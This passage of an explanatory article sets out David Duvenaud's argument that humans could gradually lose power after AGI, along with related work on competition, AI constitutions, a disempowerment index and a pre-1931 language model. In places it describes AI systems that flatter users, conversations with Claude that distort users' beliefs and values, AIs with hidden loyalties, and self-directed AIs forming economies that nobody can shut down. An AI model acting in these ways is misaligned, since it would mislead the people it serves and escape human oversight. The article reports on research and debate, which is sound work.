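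Davidson thinks advice from AI would be enough to keep those at the top in power. A few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies, and he found it hard to see how they could all lose power while truthful superintelligent assistants were warning them what was about to happen. They would have strong reasons to reach an agreement, and because they would interact repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking it. Because any loss of power would be gradual, people could also study the problem as it developed and respond better than they can now. A participant in the discussion was less sure that leaders would listen, since so many appoint bad advisers today.

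Davidson then tried to argue the other side, and was surprised by his own argument. AI companies might find that customers prefer flattery, and that honest AIs embarrass the company by describing the harm it does. They could stop selling honest AIs, then stop using them internally, and so lose the warnings those AIs would have given them. He judged this coherent but unlikely, because companies will need AIs to tell the truth wherever someone can check the answer, and that honesty might well carry over to answers no one can check.

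He has a reasonable answer to Duvenaud's first doubt, at least where few people need to agree. But it doesn't address the second, because leaders could still get excellent advice on keeping power while a citizen's own AI refuses to discuss how to take it from them.

### A small part of the Earth

People might give up on running the economy and ask only to be left alone. Duvenaud's family on its acre would use almost none of a rich machine civilisation's resources.

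Duvenaud agrees that it would cost little at first. The problem comes once the economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again (twenty doublings make an economy about a million times larger). The family uses no more land than before, but the land's opportunity cost, the value of what else could be done with the acre, keeps rising as machines get more out of each square metre. If the family's income rises more slowly than that cost, the family eventually can't afford to stay.

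He thinks people already accept a mild version of this. Supporters of property taxes defend them partly because they push older people out of houses that are now too big for them and make room for younger families. A similar tax on a human reserve could force its owners to sell without anyone breaking a promise or passing a law against humans.

Duvenaud doubted that a treaty giving humans their land in perpetuity would protect them, and asked, "Well, who are we making this deal with?" He compared humans to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified city government that likes monkeys can protect the jungle, but if the city grows house by house, somebody will eventually live next to the monkey's tree, have more children and want the land. This led him to think that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, meaning that rival powers can make agreements and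 keep them. Such coordination frightens him too, because a world that coordinates on the wrong terms may never escape them.

Wiblin replied that the machines would have better places to go. Half the Earth's surface is a negligible share of what the solar system contains, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He also argued that the great powers would have to agree on how to divide space, if only to avoid fighting over it, and could settle the human share of the Earth in the same negotiation.

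The size of space gives a single planner a good reason to leave the Earth alone. It is less reassuring if nobody is in charge, because anyone who wants a piece of land will weigh it against the cost of moving elsewhere, however much room there is in the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud accepted the point about negotiation and said he could easily imagine lasting global coordination, but he doubts it will come in time. Humans have influence now but are bad at coordinating, and by the time the world is better at it they will have less influence, so the machines may reach their agreement after people have lost their say in it.

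### Locusts, and what competition produces

A negotiated division of space also depends on all the parties preferring peace to a race. Joe Carlsmith explained why some might not in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He began with a reassuring idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the strategy-stealing assumption, which implies that good values are no disadvantage in a race. Suppose someone who wants a happy universe is competing with a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need resources first, so the good agent can copy everything the machine does until the end, then build something better than paperclips.

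The assumption fails against Carlsmith's locusts, which have no aim beyond expansion. When a locust reaches a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, wouldn't do that, so the locust expands faster. The others can't bargain with it either. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so a reliable treaty makes both better off. A locust has nothing to gain from such a treaty because it likes the race.

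Carlsmith mentions in passing that humans have a further handicap, because anyone whose values include protecting frail biological people has something to defend that a rival doesn't.

Duvenaud told Wiblin he didn't think it was crazy to expect beings like this to become influential, since human societies that were good at spreading have tended to displace the ones that stayed put. Carlsmith is more tentative. Slower settlers could keep what they hold if defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking it. Some people tell him it would be, but he doesn't share their confidence. He thinks the best futures would probably have to prevent locusts from arising or from growing powerful. That could mean enforcing limits on reproduction, space settlement or military power, and he finds the amount of control this would take very scary.

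He also warns against assuming that a locust world would have no conscious beings. Locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so they would be conscious if every sufficiently intelligent mind is.

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, is more hopeful than Duvenaud about competition. He argued in a talk at the follow-up workshop in December 2025, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), that evolution is as harsh a competition as anyone could design, yet it produced human beings. It also did not produce a single winner. Many species of plankton have coexisted for ages in a fairly uniform ocean, partly because when one species becomes very common, the others come under pressure to evolve ways of beating it.

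Millidge thinks kindness and loyalty spread because a group whose members help each other defeats individuals who fight alone. Such a group lasts only if it can deal with cheats. Anger at cheats helps it do so, as do moral rules against stealing and killing. Many animals show affection and curiosity, which suggests to him that such traits are not unique to humans and that competing AIs might develop something similar.

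He lists conditions for this. The parties must have roughly equal power, or the strongest can ignore the rest. They must gain from trade, communicate, meet repeatedly, and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate the ideal moment for every betrayal, because moral rules are shortcuts for minds that can't do that calculation. AIs should be good at remembering and communicating. But some may become far more powerful than others, and some may be clever enough not to need the shortcuts. AIs that don't need them might still cooperate, but they wouldn't have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

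If Millidge is right, the beings that win the competition may be much better than locusts. Duvenaud fears that everything non-competitive will vanish, but that would include less of what people love than it seems to. Friendship, for example, might last even if the French language did not. Millidge's argument offers much less hope for the family on its acre, because cooperation develops among parties who can help or hurt each other, and humans after AGI could do little of either. Human societies developed friendship and justice among their members while clearing the forests that other animals lived in.

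Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part in the AIs' society. He also recommends aligning as many AIs as possible, hoping that the majority will band together against the dangerous ones. But he told the workshop that he didn't "really have good answers" about what humans should do in a world of many competing AIs.

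## What institutions and research does he want, and what has come of them?

In a May 2025 Guardian essay, Duvenaud proposed four steps. The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists them as tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise and advocate for themselves, and learning how to steer civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues had suggested much the same programme four months earlier, with examples such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI.

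Governments already do versions of the first three steps in other areas. The fourth is unusual, and Duvenaud doesn't claim to know how to do it. He told 80,000 Hours that people have been living "in easy mode". They never really steered their civilisation, but they didn't need to because it depended on their work.

### Why timing matters

Because Duvenaud expects human influence to shrink as coordination improves, he thinks people have limited time to learn. He wants much better forecasting, government and ways of reaching agreement before investors and officials conclude that people aren't worth investing in or listening to. He grants that the cause isn't neglected in one sense, since nobody opposes better institutions. But he thinks people neglect designing them with language models as a new tool, and for a world in which the choice is between good outcomes and none, rather than between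 good and slightly better.

The argument is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show how long the period is. The two trends are also harder to separate than it implies. Software that helps a parliament work ten times faster would improve coordination, but would also make it easier to run the country without members of parliament.

### Who writes the rules for AI

An AI constitution is the written principles that a developer trains or tells an AI to follow. Anthropic calls its document a "constitution", and OpenAI calls its own a "Model Spec". Companies also give their chatbots a system prompt, which contains instructions that the AI receives before the user types anything. Duvenaud thinks these texts matter far more than most people realise. People used to fight over Wikipedia articles to set the accepted account of a controversy, and he expects them to fight over how ChatGPT frames it instead.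 He took the American executive order against "woke AI", issued a few weeks before his interview, as a sign that politicians had noticed.

He expects the fight over AIs' instructions to go badly at first. A politician who wants to reward a group of voters today has to pass a complicated subsidy, but could one day add a line telling the AI to put that group first. He hopes that after a period of "horrible kludge system prompts", serious people will deliberate about them as hard as countries did about their constitutions. Wiblin objected that countries make their constitutions difficult to amend, whereas companies change their AIs' instructions all the time. Duvenaud replied that governments will write such instructions into law anyway.

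A more modest idea is to require only that AIs obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Duvenaud thinks people would then just fight over what the law says, and it could specify which groups people may organise with or against. Competition between countries offers some hope. Ireland attracts companies with low taxes, and in future it might attract people by letting them write their own system prompts, though he suspects it would still add a line about not conspiring against Ireland.

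A similar objection applies to his own proposal. If there were a single, carefully deliberated constitution, a government would have only one text to capture, and rules that made it hard to amend would protect its bad clauses as well as its good ones. There is still a case for deliberating, because AIs will have instructions either way, and a few companies now write them with very little public deliberation.

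### AI that serves its user

Duvenaud thinks people may get AIs that are fully on their side only if they physically own them. He therefore favours open models, which developers publish for anyone to run and modify. He is also very worried about bioweapons, and expects governments to use that danger to justify more control than it warrants. He said his probability of doom would fall substantially if someone found a way to give everybody an open AI that refused to help with terrorism or destructive power grabs but otherwise served its user.

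An owner who can retrain a model to serve them better can often retrain it to stop refusing. Developers can try to leave knowledge about pathogens out of a model, since it is fairly distinct from other knowledge. Power grabs are harder to handle this way because they take planning and persuasion, which the organiser of a lawful protest also needs. Somebody would still have to decide whether the AI was being asked to help with a power grab or a protest.

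Duvenaud also advises Workshop Labs, a company whose founders include at least one of the two people who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay on similar themes. As he described it in August 2025, customers would upload their data to a secure server and get an AI trained to work as they do. They would pay for the hosting and keep whatever the AI earned. He told the founders they might do good by offering an alternative to companies that want to automate everyone's work centrally, but that they were doing "almost the same thing" and creating many of the same dangers. He expects the value of a person's data to fall to about zero in the long run. At best, then, the scheme would give people a few more years of income and bargaining power.

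### Coordination tools and delay

Wiblin described one tool that might help rival states, an idea he had heard from the researcher Carl Shulman. The United States and China could jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty, and each could inspect it for hidden loyalties before giving it any power. Duvenaud strongly supports developing such technology, but he warned that AIs will find it easier than humans to take part in new forms of coordination. People already try to build organisations that run themselves as software, and he expects that at least once a month for the foreseeable future, somebody will give an AI a bitcoin wallet and tell it to make money. If those AIs could coordinate well, they might form small economies that nobody could easily shut down. Even so, he would "probably" develop the tools faster.

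The simplest way to gain time would be to delay building AI much more capable than people. Duvenaud and his co-authors agreed to regularly say that a delay would be good if everyone could coordinate on it. One of them, David Krueger, wears a T-shirt reading "Just don't build AGI" to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Duvenaud thinks people discuss delay too little because it destroys wealth and isn't much fun.

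In August 2025 Duvenaud did not think a delay was very feasible. The leaders of the AI companies had accepted that AI might destroy humanity, and each concluded that he had to join the race to matter. Their companies exist partly because they failed to get along, though they were the people one might have hoped would coordinate. A public disaster might change opinion, but Duvenaud fears it would divide people as COVID did, when half the public thought the authorities had done too little and half thought they had done too much.

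He also fears that a successful delay would probably move most private work into government programmes. If someone careless or self-interested captured one of those, he said, the world would find it harder to recover. He still judged this barely better than the alternative. Since he expects competition to ruin almost everything he values, such weak support for delay shows how much he distrusts governments too.

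### The workshops

Duvenaud and his colleagues have organised three workshops on life after AGI. The first, on 14 July 2025, was about whether any good equilibria exist. The second, held alongside NeurIPS in San Diego on 3 December 2025, covered economics, culture and governance on the assumption that people could control advanced AI. The third was in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026.

The first meeting produced no plausible path to a good future, but Duvenaud was delighted that one speaker had stated a position on competition and welfare clearly enough for another to rebut it. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, agreed to speak before he had an idea to present, then came up with one for the meeting. He suggested flooding the internet with examples of AIs behaving well, so that models later trained on it would behave better by default. Duvenaud didn't think this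 would fully solve any problem, but took it as evidence that people make progress when someone asks them to.

In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he concluded that historical parallels help people think concretely about the future. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He suggested that experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculating looks amateurish. He had hoped the workshop would make more people realise that nobody has a plan, but worried it would look as if experts were "calmly handling the situation". He didn't think a conference about whether to panic would do better.

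The San Diego workshop gives his worry some support. One organiser's impression was that people mostly became less gloomy when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more gloomy when they thought about it themselves. This is only an impression, and it may be explained by the kind of person who attends such a workshop. But seeing others work is poor evidence that the work will succeed. Another participant recalled fairly little specific discussion of politics and economics after AGI, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

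The Berkeley meeting took up the same question as the first. According to its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, participants would discuss whether any equilibrium preserves non-competitive human values, what it would mean for AIs to be independent economic actors, and where AIs' values will come from. The programme included the AI researcher Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Krueger on how a pause would work. The organisers do not appear to have published an overall account of the meeting's conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether anyone there offered the plausible path Duvenaud had found missing.

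### Measuring a loss of influence

Anyone who wants to track AI's influence first has to decide what to count. Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus and co-wrote the 2025 paper, has been working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, to which Duvenaud has contributed a little. The index is meant to turn the theory into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters can answer with probabilities, so that people can disagree with Duvenaud without having to write a paper or go on a podcast.

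He suggested one measure, the rate of sexually transmitted disease, mainly to show how hard this is. The same sharp fall in the rate could happen because people had become so isolated that they no longer met, because medicine had improved, or because people had found relationships in virtual reality that they liked better than the old kind.

More important measures have the same problem. If people make better decisions with AI advice, they may be gaining power, or they may be learning to depend on something that will later take that power away. Duvenaud compares humanity to a turkey that the farmer feeds every day. Each meal is evidence that the farmer means well, and also that he is fattening the turkey for slaughter.

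The dispute over who counts as human could also make the figures misleading. If hybrids of humans and AIs came to be counted as human, the human share of GDP could stay above 10% while ordinary people got almost nothing.

Duvenaud's theory suggests a partial solution to the turkey problem, which is to measure how much institutions need people rather than how well they treat them. Statisticians could track the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages, or the number of soldiers who would have to cooperate in a coup. These figures could fall long before anyone's life got worse. But only someone who already believed that governments treat people well because they need them would see the fall as a warning.

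### The study of Claude conversations

Duvenaud co-wrote a narrower study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), of about 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had an AI classify the conversations instead of reading them all themselves. The study looked for three ways a conversation might disempower the user: distorting their beliefs about the facts, distorting their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values.

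The classifier rated each kind on a scale that started at "none". For beliefs about facts, a conversation got that rating if Claude gave accurate information, corrected misunderstandings and encouraged the user to check their ideas against reality. The classifier found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and they rose over the period the researchers examined.

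Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Duvenaud's two-thumbs-up test depends on people thinking it over, which most of the users in the study hadn't had time to do. Their ratings suggest that immediate approval is a bad substitute for considered approval.

The study measured the potential for harm, so it can't establish how many people were harmed, and it covers only one company's product. It also can't test Duvenaud's claim about society. A woman might get excellent advice from Claude in every conversation and still lose her job to an AI, live under a government that no longer needs her taxes, and have a vote that changes nothing. His theory could therefore be true even if the rate were zero, and a much higher rate would not confirm it.

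He wants companies to publish more data of this kind. He praised the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work people use Claude for, and said that although no single company could fix the problem, each could help others see what was happening.

### A language model from 1930

In his most technical project, Duvenaud wants to ask an AI to write the newspaper headlines of 2035 rather than forecast particular statistics, since nobody knows which ones will matter by then. Today's models do this badly, and no one can check their answers for years, so he wants to practise on past years, where the outcomes are already known.

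The first step is to train a language model only on text from before a certain date, say the end of 1930. The second is to calculate how likely the model is to write a real headline from 1940. A language model produces text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece, so multiplying the probabilities of the headline's pieces gives the probability of the whole headline. The third step is to improve the scaffolding, meaning the prompts and extra training that turn a model into a forecaster, until the model gives later headlines higher probabilities. Finally, researchers apply the same scaffolding to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask it about 2035.

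The choice of yes-or-no questions would reveal part of the answer to the old model, although asking them seems simpler. People looking back mostly ask about wars that happened. If a visitor from the future asked Duvenaud whether he feared that Lithuania would invade Canada, he would start to worry, and a model that learned from such questions would expect everything it was asked about. Headlines avoid this problem because their probabilities have to add up to one, so a model can't call them all likely. But the score then depends on style. A model that foresaw an election result but not the winner's new nickname could score worse than one that had guessed the nickname.

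The worst problem is leakage, which Duvenaud called the "Achilles heel" of the approach. Later knowledge gets into the training text through a wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. A language model can help clean the text, for example by flagging a document dated to the 1930s that mentions "genetic engineering", which nobody wrote about then.

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, announced a first model in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) reports that the team trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. They released a basic version and a chat version under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. They did not release the training text, but Willison hoped they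 would later.

The team also tried the second step, using short descriptions of historical events instead of headlines. In a passage of the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they wrote that events after the cutoff were more surprising to the model, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that the surprise then levelled off. This would be expected of a model with little information about later decades, but it isn't yet evidence that anyone can make it forecast them.

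Some later knowledge did get in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that talkie can name the American president in 1936. Even a little leakage could mislead the project, because scaffolding that seemed to improve forecasts of the 1930s might only be helping the model recall what happened, which would not help a model forecast 2035.

Duvenaud wanted several groups to work on such models, and by late 2026 several were. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists other such models. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1913. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so it is useful for testing forecasts about more recent times.

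Duvenaud eventually wants to forecast what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. He argues that companies already have reasons to predict prices, but few have reasons to predict the effects of policies. A politician who wanted rivals to accept a burdensome agreement could point to a neutral forecast that they would all suffer without it.

Testing a model on the past is least useful for judging its forecasts of what a policy would do, because we can only see what followed from the policies that governments chose. A model could predict headlines well and still be wrong about a policy's effects. The forecaster would also have its own system prompt, and if Duvenaud is right about how hard governments will fight over system prompts, rivals may not accept it as neutral. He agreed that history is speeding up and becoming harder to predict, but he hopes that testing on the past will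 at least show which kinds of forecast deserve trust.

### An appeal to other fields

Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in every field this work involves except computer science. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted his analysis to be so "insultingly naive" that it would provoke sociologists, historians and economists into doing better. He was harshest about economists. He said most of them stop their models at the point where machines make human workers more productive, and treat anything beyond it as unimaginable. He would also like more people to build simulated villages and small economies out of language models. These simulations are still far too simple, but they allow more detail than ordinary economic models.

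He thinks so few academics had taken up the subject because, in his own field, most colleagues who believed that AGI might be near had left for AI companies, and those who stayed tended to doubt that it was coming. He hears the same doubt from philosophers, statisticians and economists, who wonder how a machine could ever do their jobs. His appeal seems to have had some effect, since the programme in Berkeley included Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve. The public has had less time to get used to the idea, which reached American news readers in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.
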